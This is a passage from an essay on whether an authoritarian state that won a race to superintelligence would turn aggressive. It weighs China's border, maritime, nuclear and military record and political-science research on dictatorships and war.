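China has kept its border treaties better than its agreements with Tibet and Hong Kong. None of the neighbours that settled a border with China has since lost land to a Chinese attack. These neighbours are independent states that can refuse to cooperate if China cheats them, while Tibet and Hong Kong had nobody to enforce their agreements once Chinese troops were there.

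### The South China Sea ruling and economic pressure

In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified. The tribunal ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for the "historic rights" it claimed across most of the South China Sea, and that it had violated Philippine rights to fish and drill for oil. China had refused to take part and called the ruling null and void. It had opted out of compulsory arbitration on sea boundaries and argued that this exempted it from the case, but the tribunal found that the case concerned other matters. Other great powers have also ignored rulings against them, as America did when it lost a case to Nicaragua at the International Court of Justice in 1986.

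In September 2015, beside President Obama, Xi Jinping said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Within three years China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the islands it had built there. Chinese coastguard ships now regularly fire water cannon at Philippine boats. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coastguard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China has controlled since 2012.

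China often punishes governments through trade. It stopped buying most Norwegian salmon after the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize went to a Chinese dissident, and blocked Philippine bananas in 2012. It forced South Korean shops in China to close after Seoul accepted an American missile-defence system. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020, China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China then told its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood.

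These measures have hurt particular industries but have rarely changed a government's policy. Australia did not back down, and China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024. The United States uses sanctions more widely than China does, so economic pressure alone is poor evidence of unusual aggression. But China often uses such pressure to punish foreigners for what they say, which suggests that a much stronger China might try to limit criticism abroad even if it had no interest in conquest.

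### Taiwan

Taiwan is where China is most likely to start a major war. China's government claims the island and has never renounced using force to take it. In late December 2025, Chinese forces held live-fire exercises around Taiwan that simulated a blockade of its main ports. Taiwan counted nearly 90 military aircraft and about 30 ships on the first day, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). Chinese forces have also practised landing vehicles over a floating bridge made of civilian ships. UNIAN's *Китай остаточно випередив США за закупівлею зброї для армії* reports that satellite images in November 2026 showed about 279 military aircraft at airfields in western China, apparently for a large unannounced exercise.

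China may now spend more on military equipment than America does. The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024 and America $152 billion. CBS News published the findings in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The estimate for China depends on how one adjusts for lower Chinese prices, and some researchers think it is too high. America's total military spending in 2025 was still nearly three times China's, at $954 billion to $336 billion.

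The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 (Taipei Times, 2025). But in March 2026 American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification, and would prefer to achieve it without force (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). The agencies added that Chinese officials consider a landing extremely challenging and likely to fail (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). If the risk of failure is the main thing holding China's leaders back, better weapons would remove that restraint.

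### Nuclear weapons

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and immediately promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Mao wanted the bomb so that other nuclear powers could not threaten him, and he thought a small arsenal was enough for that. His successors agreed until Xi took power, according to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025). As late as 2020, China had about 200 warheads, while America had nearly 4,000.

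China's handling of its nuclear weapons is better evidence of restraint than its promise not to use them first. It stored its warheads separately from its missiles, which made it difficult for China to launch a surprise attack. It also didn't use nuclear weapons against Vietnam in 1979, even though Vietnam had none and the Chinese army was doing badly. But Vietnam's alliance with the Soviet Union gave China another reason to be careful.

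China's nuclear arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, perhaps 34 of them deployed. America has about 3,700 and Russia 4,400, and each has deployed roughly 1,800, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026).

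The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. By SIPRI's count, China added only about 20 in 2025, and it would now have to build between 75 and 95 a year to reach that number. But Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, warns that the Pentagon has a record of underestimating the growth of China's arsenal. He quotes the general then in charge of America's nuclear forces as saying that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

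China has also changed how it could use its nuclear weapons. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that it has added about 350 missile silos and put missiles in some 100 of them. In December 2024 it test-fired several long-range missiles in quick succession. It is building a warning system that would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones landed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that in July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the first full-range test of that model.

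Many scholars think China is expanding its nuclear arsenal to protect its ability to retaliate. America might destroy most of a small arsenal in a first strike and shoot down the few missiles that survived, so a cautious Chinese planner would want more missiles, ready to launch sooner. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) describes the build-up as part of a growing security dilemma between the two countries. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government gave a similar explanation, blaming American missile defence. It also repeated its promise of no first use and denied that it would ever join an arms race.

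Others see ambition behind the nuclear build-up. A secure arsenal could discourage America from defending Taiwan, which would give China more freedom to attack the island with conventional weapons. Cheng summarises one American research centre's view that Xi wants the arsenal as part of a drive for a "dominant position" in the world. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, sees both insecurity and ambition, and argues that Xi's closed circle of loyalists has let the arsenal grow with little debate.

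Both explanations fit the numbers. Even with 1,000 warheads, China could not disarm America, but it could be confident of its ability to retaliate, and that confidence could make an attack on Taiwan more tempting. Cheng finds that China's doctrine and operations still follow its no-first-use policy, but thinks Chinese leaders might drop the policy if they faced an existential threat. They could see a superintelligent rival able to disable China's missiles as such a threat.

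### What scholars think China wants

In a 2003 article, Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, examined whether China was trying to overturn the international order. He looked at how many international organisations it had joined and how well it followed their rules. He found that China had become more cooperative since Mao's time and that the evidence did not clearly show a desire to overturn the order. But China's economy was then less than a fifth the size of America's at market exchange rates, so his findings are weak evidence of what a stronger China would want.

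David Kang and two colleagues reached a similar view in *What Does China Want?* (2025), after studying 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They concluded that China's aims are long-standing and limited, and mostly concern stability at home and control of places that Chinese governments have claimed for generations, such as Taiwan and Tibet. One phrase they studied was the official assurance that China does not intend to replace the United States, though a government that did intend to would probably say the same thing.

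Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has a long-term plan to replace American influence with its own. He draws on party documents and memoirs to describe three stages. After the Soviet collapse, China quietly tried to weaken American influence in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis it began to build its own influence there, and after 2016 it extended the effort to the whole world. In his account, the strategy changed each time Chinese leaders revised their estimate of American power. If he is right, much of China's earlier restraint was a response to American strength and would fade as that strength declined.

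Doshi's evidence is better than Kang's on this point, because leaders addressing party members have less reason to reassure foreigners. But replacing America as the leading power would not require conquering it, just as America replaced Britain without a war between them. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery argues that supporters of racing talk as if China would overthrow the American government, when the evidence mostly concerns China's wish for prestige or its fear of being overthrown itself. He points out that China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while America has more than 700 bases.

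Panickssery overstates China's restraint when he writes that it has never attacked a country it did not border or tried to topple a foreign government. In the early fifteenth century a Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka and carried off a local king. Mao's government armed and trained communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and Thailand. Deng ended most of this support by the 1980s, so China stopped trying to spread its ideology by force just as it was growing richer. This is some evidence that weakness was not all that held China back.

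### Xi's power over the army

Mao could override his colleagues, as he did over Korea. After he died in 1976, Deng and other party elders introduced term limits and shared decision-making to prevent another ruler like him, although Deng still dominated the decision to invade Vietnam. A group of leaders governed China together for most of the long peace since that invasion.

Xi has undone much of this system. He has taken a third term and removed most of the generals who might have been able to oppose him. The Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022, including Xi as chairman. By the end of January 2026, five of the other six had been dismissed, expelled from the party or placed under investigation. Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, was among those under investigation. He was a long-standing ally of Xi's and one of the few commanders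 who had fought in a war, against Vietnam.

The purges have hit especially hard in the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. The Pentagon thinks the purges may reduce readiness for a while but produce a more capable force later (Erickson 2025). Corruption was a real problem in the Chinese military, so Xi may have had reasons other than protecting his own power.

China has moved a long way towards personalist dictatorship. No army body now seems able to stop Xi, though the party's leaders might still be able to remove him. The purges probably make an invasion of Taiwan less likely in the short run, because new commanders need time to prepare, but they make a bad decision more likely in the longer run. Blomberg and Fritsch at least told Hitler that he was risking war with Britain and France, but a Chinese general who has watched five of Xi's senior commanders fall may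 prefer to keep quiet.

### Whether restraint came from weakness

For most of the time since 1949, China could not have conquered Taiwan or beaten America at sea, so the fact that it didn't try is weak evidence about its preferences. Panickssery raises this objection to his own argument. In 1895, America had a tiny army and rarely acted outside its own continent, so a European might have ignored its industry. Three years later, America went to war with Spain and took the Philippines.

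Cases in which China was clearly the stronger side are more useful. China compromised with Burma, Mongolia and Kazakhstan, though it was much stronger than each of them, and it could have kept more of the land it took from India in 1962. These cases are evidence against the idea that Chinese leaders take whatever they can. But the land was mostly remote and poor, and China wanted its neighbours' help against rebels, so it lost little by showing restraint.

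China had overwhelming power over Tibet and Hong Kong and cared a great deal about both. It took full control of them, breaking its written promises not to. It considered both Chinese territory, as it does Taiwan, so Taiwan could expect little restraint from a China with a decisive advantage. There is no comparable case for countries China does not claim, because it has never had that much power over a foreign country whose cooperation it did not need.

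## What studies of many wars say about dictatorships

Germany, the Soviet Union and China are only three dictatorships, and others would give different impressions. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years without starting a war against another country. Idi Amin of Uganda invaded Tanzania after seven years in power. Political scientists try to avoid relying on selected examples by studying every country over many decades.

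### How researchers build the datasets

Researchers usually give each pair of countries one row of data per year, so France and Germany have one row for 1960 and another for 1961. A world of 190 countries has nearly 18,000 pairs. Researchers who want to know which side started a conflict list each pair twice, once with each country as the possible attacker. Others use one row per country per year, which is simpler but leaves out whom the country was facing.

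For each row, researchers record whether a militarised dispute began, meaning that one government threatened, displayed or used military force against another. They often study disputes rather than wars because wars, which the standard dataset defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, are rare. Disputes range from Germany's invasion of Poland to the "cod wars" of the 1970s, in which Icelandic patrol boats cut British trawlers' nets and collided with Royal Navy frigates.

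Researchers then estimate how much a country's political system changes the chance of a dispute when other things are equal. They control for distance, because countries such as Paraguay and Mongolia stay at peace when neither can reach the other. They also control for relative power, and for alliances because most democracies were on the same side in the Cold War and might have kept the peace with one another for that reason alone.

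In Reiter, Downes and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016), a set of reviews of a book on dictators and war, Hein Goemans complains that adding rows to a dataset does not always add evidence. Fifty quiet years between two countries are not fifty independent observations, and treating them that way makes a result look more certain than it is.

### The democratic peace

The best-known result in this field is that democracies very rarely fight wars against each other. Whether they have ever done so depends on how "democracy" and "war" are defined. India and Pakistan both had elected governments when they fought over Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999. Britain declared war on democratic Finland in 1941, because Finland was fighting the Soviet Union alongside Germany, but British and Finnish forces hardly fought each other.

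Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated in 2021 that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain away the link between democracy and peace. By their measure, this link is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Democracies are much less distinctive in their conflicts with non-democracies. Many studies have found that democracies take part in about as many wars as other countries do, although some find that they start somewhat fewer disputes. The democratic peace does not cover the United States and China, because only one of them is a democracy. It therefore gives China no reason to expect restraint from an America with superintelligence, though it does give France good reason to.

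Scholars explain the democratic peace in several ways:

- **Norms.** Democratic politicians are used to settling disagreements by compromise and expect other democrats to do the same. They do not expect it of dictators.
- **Institutions.** A democratic leader has to persuade a legislature and voters who will pay for the war. When both governments face this delay, they have time to negotiate.
- **Information.** A free press and an opposition make it harder to bluff, so each side can judge how far the other will go.
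- **Fear of defeat.** Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in 1999 that a leader who depends on millions of voters cannot buy them all off after losing a war. Such a leader fights hard and avoids enemies who would also fight hard, which includes other democracies.

Whether norms or fear of defeat restrain democracies matters a great deal for superintelligence, because a democracy that had become invincible would no longer fear defeat, though norms might still restrain it.

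### Rosato's and Gibler's objections

Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that neither norms nor institutions work as these theories require. Democracies fought colonial wars that had little to do with self-defence, and during the Cold War America helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile. Dictators also have at least as much to fear from losing a war, since those who fall from power are more likely than democratic leaders to be exiled, imprisoned or killed. Rosato thinks American power kept the peace among the democracies of Western Europe and the Americas after 1945.

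Branislav Slantchev and two colleagues replied that a theory about probabilities can hold despite some counterexamples. David Kinsella added that colonial wars do not contradict a claim about pairs of democracies, because the conquered peoples did not have democratic states. These replies defend the democratic peace as a statistical result, but they give a weak country that is not a democracy little reason to feel safe.

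Douglas Gibler thinks secure borders produce both democracy and peace, rather than democracy producing peace. A government that fears for its territory keeps a large army and concentrates power at home. Once its borders are settled, it can shrink the army and share power. In a 2007 article, he accounted for several signs of a stable border and found that two states both being democracies no longer had a measurable effect on disputes between them.

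Johann Park and Patrick James answered in 2015 that democracies are more peaceful with each other even when they disagree about territory. Imai and Lo's calculation also makes it unlikely that secure borders explain the whole pattern. Gibler may still be partly right, and his argument is a reason to look at a country's unsettled borders as well as its constitution. China's territorial disputes are mainly over Taiwan, the Indian border and the surrounding seas.

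### Weeks's four kinds of dictatorship

Most early studies put all dictatorships in one category. The political scientist Jessica Weeks divided them by whether anyone inside the regime can punish the leader and whether civilians or military officers are in charge. She did this first in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and then in her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). To classify each regime, she used data from the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who had asked experts on each country standard questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces.

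| Type | Who can remove the leader | Example | Country-years, 1945–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elite | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | 627 |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina in the early 1980s | 294 |
| Boss (civilian leader) | Nobody | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 548 |
| Strongman (military leader) | Nobody | Egypt under Nasser | 584 |

Machines correspond roughly to party dictatorships, and bosses and strongmen to personalist ones.

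Weeks expects leaders whom nobody can remove to be more aggressive because they suffer less from defeat, keep more of the gains from victory, and surround themselves with flatterers, which leads them to overestimate their chances. Officers add a further risk because they benefit from military build-ups and tend to doubt that diplomacy will work.

Her results mostly fit. According to Reiter and colleagues, bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to start militarised disputes, and strongmen were the most likely of all. Juntas also started more disputes than democracies, while machines started them at about the same rate as democracies. But the chance that a given country will start a dispute with another in a given year is usually well below 1%, so even a dictator twice as likely as average to start one would leave most countries alone in most years.

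Other studies reach similar conclusions. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, cite earlier evidence that single-party regimes are somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and that personalist regimes are more prone to conflict. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* finds that military governments run by a single officer start wars more often than those run by a group of officers who can check one another. It also finds that military rulers start conflicts where a territorial dispute already exists, which fits Gibler's emphasis on borders.

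Weeks generally classes China after 1976 as a machine. Dan Reiter, who introduced the reviews, therefore suggested in 2016 that China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Xi's purges have since moved China towards the boss category, so the same theory now implies a higher risk of such disputes.

### How far the machine result can be trusted

The finding that machines behave like democracies is the most hopeful one for anyone worried about an authoritarian winner, but the four types cover only about two-fifths of the non-democratic country-years in Weeks's data. The rest are new or unstable regimes and others that Geddes had not classified, such as Iran and the Gulf monarchies. Alex Weisiger, another of the reviewers, points out that some of these might well count as machines, and including them could change the result.

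More than 60% of the machine years also come from communist countries. Communists who believed that history was on their side might have avoided risky wars for that reason, whatever their institutions. But in a preliminary test, Weisiger found that the peaceful record came mainly from the non-communist machines, such as Mexico, Kenya, Tanzania and Malaysia. That helps Weeks's theory but makes her result less useful for judging China, because none of those countries was a great power or had a plausible chance of dominating its region.

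Alexander Downes objects that Weeks assumes civilian rulers control their armies. In imperial Japan, officers could bring down a civilian government and start fighting without its approval. Weeks answers that she classes Japan in 1937 as a junta for this reason, despite its civilian prime minister. Her answer is reasonable, but it means a regime can change type without a visible change in its constitution.

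Goemans argues that people who can remove a leader may also push him into war. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the Argentine junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, depended on Admiral Jorge Anaya, who wanted the islands. Goemans counts 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 38% fell by irregular means such as coups, and three-quarters of those suffered exile, prison or death. Galtieri therefore had reason to risk the invasion. Weeks replies that the junta's members had wanted the invasion before they took power, and that Galtieri later went to prison for invading.

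In both accounts, the decision depends heavily on what the elite wants, so a party elite that wanted Taiwan as much as its leader did would not restrain him much.

### Who wins wars

Reiter and Allan Stam studied the outcomes of wars from 1816 to 1987 in *Democracies at War* (2002). Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, and dictatorships won 60% of theirs. When another country attacked first, democracies won 63% and dictatorships 34%.

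Reiter and Stam's main explanation for why democracies win more often is that democratic leaders start only the wars they expect to win, because voters punish defeat. They also think that democracies' soldiers fight with more initiative. Downes reanalysed the data in 2009 and disputed the finding that democracies win more often. Reiter and Stam had left out wars that ended in a draw, such as Korea, and had counted countries that joined a war later as if they had been attacked. When Downes changed both choices, democracies no longer had a reliable advantage.

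Weeks found that machines were as likely as democracies to win wars, while bosses and strongmen lost more often and were more likely to keep power after a defeat. Saddam Hussein, for example, lost Kuwait in 1991 but ruled Iraq for another 12 years. Her result for juntas is fragile because four of their eight wars were Japan's. She counts three losses among the eight, but Weisiger shows that counting Japan's wars differently would make juntas look as unsuccessful as personalist regimes.

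If Reiter and Stam are right, democracies are cautious about war partly because they fear losing. They have less reason to hold back when they expect an easy victory, and their treatment of much weaker peoples shows what they might do then.

### Democracies and weaker countries

The standard dataset lists colonial wars separately from wars between states, because most conquered peoples did not have internationally recognised governments. A study that uses only the list of wars between states therefore omits many of the cases in which democracies had an overwhelming advantage.

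Britain had an elected parliament and most of its men could vote when its army reached Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898. British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery killed roughly 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost fewer than 50 men. Britain then governed Sudan, formally together with Egypt, until 1956. From 1899 to 1902, America fought Filipinos who wanted independence. About 20,000 Filipino fighters died, along with perhaps 200,000 civilians, mostly from hunger and disease. American anti-imperialists campaigned against the war, but President McKinley won re-election during it.

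Elections did not stop democracies from conquering weaker peoples, but they gave opponents of colonial wars a peaceful way to end them. France fought for more than seven years to keep Algeria, in a war that killed several hundred thousand Algerians, but in 1961 its voters approved Algerian self-determination by a large majority. Portugal, a dictatorship, went on fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea until its officers overthrew the government in 1974.

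The United States also often used force in Latin America before the Cold War. War on the Rocks (2019) lists interventions in several countries, including an eight-year occupation of the Dominican Republic. After Congress created the CIA in 1947, American governments turned to covert action. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. They included assassination plots, coups and interference in elections.

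Most of these attempts failed. According to the Modern War Institute, fewer than 40% of the covert operations installed a new regime. The 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion left Fidel Castro in power in Cuba and pushed him closer to Moscow. Some targets were dictatorships, and many operations were part of a contest with a Soviet government that was doing similar things. Even so, the count is high for a country whose leaders said they respected other nations' right to choose their governments. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-3* (2021) also draws this contrast.

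Presidents may have kept these operations secret because they knew the public would object, which suggests that democratic norms had some force. But the secrecy also kept voters from restraining the presidents. Most of the operations eventually became public, often too late to help the governments they had targeted.

### Whether repression at home predicts aggression abroad

Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence against the Chinese Communist Party concerns its treatment of people in China. Several researchers have tested whether a government's treatment of people at home predicts its conduct towards foreigners, and most have found a connection.

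Burke-White (2004) looked at wars since 1990 and concluded that governments which systematically abuse their citizens are the most likely to commit aggression, but the period was short and had few wars. Caprioli and Trumbore (2006), in *Human Rights Rogues in Interstate Disputes, 1980–2001*, used a larger sample. They scored countries on ethnic discrimination, discrimination against women, and abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. The worst offenders were more likely to be involved in militarised disputes, and in violent ones.

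But a state can be involved in a dispute it didn't start. Ethnic discrimination, for example, can lead to a rebellion that brings in neighbouring countries.

In *Repression and International Conflict*, a master's report at the University of Texas, Hummel (2014) compared killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment in one year with international disputes in the next, for the years 1976 to 2004. Repressive governments were more likely to start a dispute, even after she controlled for regime type, civil war and military strength. Other countries almost never started disputes with the most repressive governments.

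Hummel's explanation is that mass repression requires sacrifices from a government, so it shows foreigners that the government is willing to use force. It also builds up the security forces and silences people who might oppose a war. On this account, a government may repress because it is already preparing for a conflict, making the repression a warning sign rather than a cause of the conflict. War and foreign threats also make governments more repressive. Measuring repression a year before the conflict reduces this problem but does not remove it, because governments often see a conflict coming.

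Andrew Enterline and Kristian Gleditsch, however, concluded in 2000 that leaders who face unrest at home choose repression and foreign conflict independently of each other. They studied how leaders respond to domestic threats, a narrower question than Hummel's.

Other studies suggest that the risk of conflict depends on how two governments compare as well as on the character of each. Sobek, Abouharb and Ingram (2006), in *The Human Rights Peace*, examined pairs of countries from 1980 to 2001 and found that conflict was less likely when both respected human rights, whether or not they were democracies. Peterson and Graham (2011), in *Shared Human Rights Norms and Military Conflict*, argue that similarity itself makes conflict less likely, so two abusive governments may be less likely to fight than an abusive government and a respectful one. If so, some of the danger between America and China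 comes from the difference between them, and the repressive side might act more mildly towards other dictatorships.

These studies give limited support to Aschenbrenner's inference. A very repressive government is more likely than an average one to threaten or use force abroad. But the studies count disputes, most of which are small, and getting into more border incidents is very different from trying to rule the world.

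### States without rivals

Every government in these datasets had to consider the risk of retaliation. Even in the 1990s, when the United States was far stronger than any rival, Russia could have destroyed American cities. No state has ever had a decisive advantage over all the others, so the datasets contain no example of one.

Researchers measure relative power, but their estimates of its effects provide little evidence about a state a hundred times stronger than its nearest rival. Extending the estimates to such a state would assume that power keeps having the same effect far beyond the cases studied.

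The theories are a better guide than the estimates, but they do not agree. Weeks argues that a party elite restrains its leader partly because it would remove him for losing a war. Reiter and Stam think voters restrain democratic leaders in the same way. A ruler who could not lose would have little to fear from elites or voters, so the differences between regimes might shrink. They would shrink less if civilian elites dislike war itself or if democratic norms are strong. Goemans points out that each of Weeks's regime types combines the harm from defeat, the benefits of victory, the harm from fighting and the chance of winning, so her data cannot show which of these keeps regimes with a civilian party elite peaceful.

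Disputes might also disappear even if the stronger side showed no restraint. In theories that treat war as failed bargaining, countries fight partly because they are unsure who would win. A country facing an invincible rival would be sure of losing and would probably give in, much as the Czechoslovak army had orders not to resist the Soviet-led invasion in 1968. A researcher counting disputes in a world dominated by such a state might find hardly any and conclude that its ruler was peaceful.

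## How superintelligence could change a winner's conduct

Ambitious rulers have held back in the past because they feared retaliation, war took lives and money, their soldiers and officials could refuse orders, and they needed foreign trade. History provides good evidence for each of these restraints, but no past state shows how a ruler without rivals would behave. Whether superintelligence would remove the restraints depends on technology that nobody has built, so the answers rest on reasoning, some of it guesswork.

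### Fear of retaliation

Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest restraint to remove, because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at once. A single American missile submarine carries around 90 warheads, so a state that found and destroyed 13 of America's 14 submarines could still lose dozens of cities to the last one.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make it practical to launch a counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. The war might then last only hours and leave the loser at the attacker's mercy.

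Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. But they said in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that if AI did undermine deterrence, one state could become unrivalled in its power to "threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries" (Rodriguez, 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*).

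There are physical reasons to doubt that superintelligence would make a disarming nuclear strike safe. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so finding submarines would take new sensors or huge numbers of underwater drones as well as better software. The other side can also move its launchers, build decoys or prepare to fire on warning. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack, so even a ruler whose AI estimated a 99% chance of success would be risking his own cities on an untested plan.

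Besides firing missiles, a losing government might retaliate by releasing an engineered disease. Such weapons can be hard to find, and the Soviet Union hid an enormous germ weapons programme for years. The winner would have to be confident that it had found all of the loser's means of retaliation.

### The cost of war

Superintelligence could spare a country most of its own casualties in war by replacing soldiers with machines. Some evidence suggests that governments use force more readily when none of their own people can die. The CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 killed at least 2,000 people without putting any pilots at risk. Congress never voted on the campaign, and most Americans polled approved of it. Drone strikes on militants are much more limited than conquering a country, but the campaign suggests that voters restrain wars partly because of deaths on their own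 side.

Countries have often lost more soldiers and spent more money occupying a country than invading it, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Robot police could keep both losses low. Somebody would still have to order the killing, though, and might be reluctant to do so even with no soldiers at risk. Truman's distress about the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had nothing to do with American casualties.

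### People who can refuse

In a passage that Panickssery quotes, Dario Amodei argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. But this restraint is unreliable. Xu went to prison, and other commanders cleared Beijing's streets.

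Obedient machines would remove this restraint more completely than any other, because they would only have to follow orders at home, not defeat a foreign army or find a submarine. They would also weaken the party elite, because a general or minister is dangerous to a ruler when other people follow him, and the machines would not. The elite's power to remove a leader seems to have made some dictatorships more cautious abroad.

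The ruler would still depend on whoever trains and updates the machines, since they could change what the machines obey. A ruler who cannot understand his own superintelligence has to trust either his engineers or the system itself. If nobody learns to make such systems obey reliably, winning the race will not give any ruler this kind of power.

### Trade

Trade has restrained rulers only some of the time. In 1981, Andropov cited the prospect of Western sanctions as a reason not to invade Poland, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the main buyer of its gas.

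No country today could make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that a leader in AI could eventually do without its trading partners, though its output would fall at first. Suppose one country makes more than half of the world's output, and a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. That country still makes more than half of the world's output, and if its economy then doubles every year, it recovers quickly.

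At first, though, the country leading in AI might depend on other countries more than before. It would have plenty of AI scientists but too few factories, workers and raw materials for them to direct. Forethought therefore expects most of the first advanced robots to come from factories outside the leading country. If so, a ruler might still depend on foreign suppliers well after he stopped needing his own soldiers.

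### Motives that might also disappear

Rulers have also started wars for reasons that superintelligence might remove. Hitler said Germany needed land to feed itself. Stalin wanted a belt of obedient countries between the Soviet Union and Germany. China has tended to use force in border disputes when it thought its position was weakening. A country that used superintelligence to get limitless cheap energy, synthetic food and an unbeatable defence would have none of these problems.

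Scarcity is probably the easiest of these motives to dismiss, since ordinary technology had already made Hitler's argument obsolete by the 1950s. But some things stay scarce however rich a country becomes. Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons of history and national pride, and no technology can make a second one. Only one country can be the most admired, and greater wealth will not make a leader forget the past humiliations he resents.

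Fear of overthrow can tempt a ruler to start a war to rally the public, but it can also make him avoid a war he might lose. It also led China to compromise over its borders. A regime with nothing to fear at home would lose this motive for both war and compromise.

The first government with superintelligence might still feel insecure, because it would know that others could build it too, perhaps within months. It could relax if it thought its lead was permanent, but if it expected to lose that lead, it would have a very strong reason for preventive war. It might decide that it had to stop everyone else's research to be safe. Enforcing that would require inspectors or spies in every country with a data centre, so a government with purely defensive aims could end up dominating the world.

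### Two predictions

One can argue that an authoritarian winner's past restraint came from weakness and would end once it was strong. A reader who replied to Panickssery wrote that if China alone had superintelligence and could take over the world easily, with almost no downside and a very high chance of success, "obviously they would do so". One can also argue that a rich regime, secure at home and abroad, would have little reason to conquer anyone.

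China's peaceful decades since 1979 are only weak evidence about whether it is a contented state or a patient expansionist. After the Cold War its leaders followed a maxim about hiding one's strength and biding one's time, and a patient expansionist would have behaved much like a contented state. Suppose a contented China was certain to avoid a large war in those years and an expansionist China had a 90% chance of avoiding one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think there is about a 53% chance that China is contented.

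A winner that could easily conquer other countries would not necessarily do so, because ease is not in itself a reason to want conquest. The United States could easily overrun the Bahamas but has no wish to. When conquest is that easy, a weak motive is enough to bring it about, but a little goodwill or indifference is enough to prevent it if the country already has everything it needs. The winner's conduct would then depend on preferences that have never mattered much before, because difficulty and fear had always outweighed them.

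The same reader asked Panickssery why so many people believe the Chinese Communist Party wants to rule the world if it doesn't. The reader guessed that they see the word "communist" and assume a duty to export revolution, which Soviet leaders once professed. Panickssery relies on former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who contrasted an American belief in spreading American values everywhere with a Chinese belief that China's institutions are not meant for others. If Kissinger was right, an all-powerful China might care less than an all-powerful America about how foreigners govern themselves. But Mao's government armed foreign revolutionaries, so this attitude is not fixed.

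### Conquest, domination and being left alone

People who warn of a Chinese victory often mean different things by it. Panickssery sorts their claims into three: that China would overthrow Western governments, that it would gain so much wealth and prestige that other countries would copy it, and that it would make its own regime impossible to overthrow. *Situational Awareness*, like much of the debate, discusses world conquest and total control at home together, though a government could want either without the other.

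Conquest needs the most. The winner has to defeat or disarm everyone, nuclear powers included, and then want to govern them.

Domination can stop well short of that. During the Cold War, Finland kept its elections and its market economy, but its politicians and publishers took care not to offend Moscow. The Finnish translation of Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* had to be published in Sweden. A far stronger China could use trade as it does now to make much of the world as careful as Finland was. It could also sell friendly dictators the means to stay in power.

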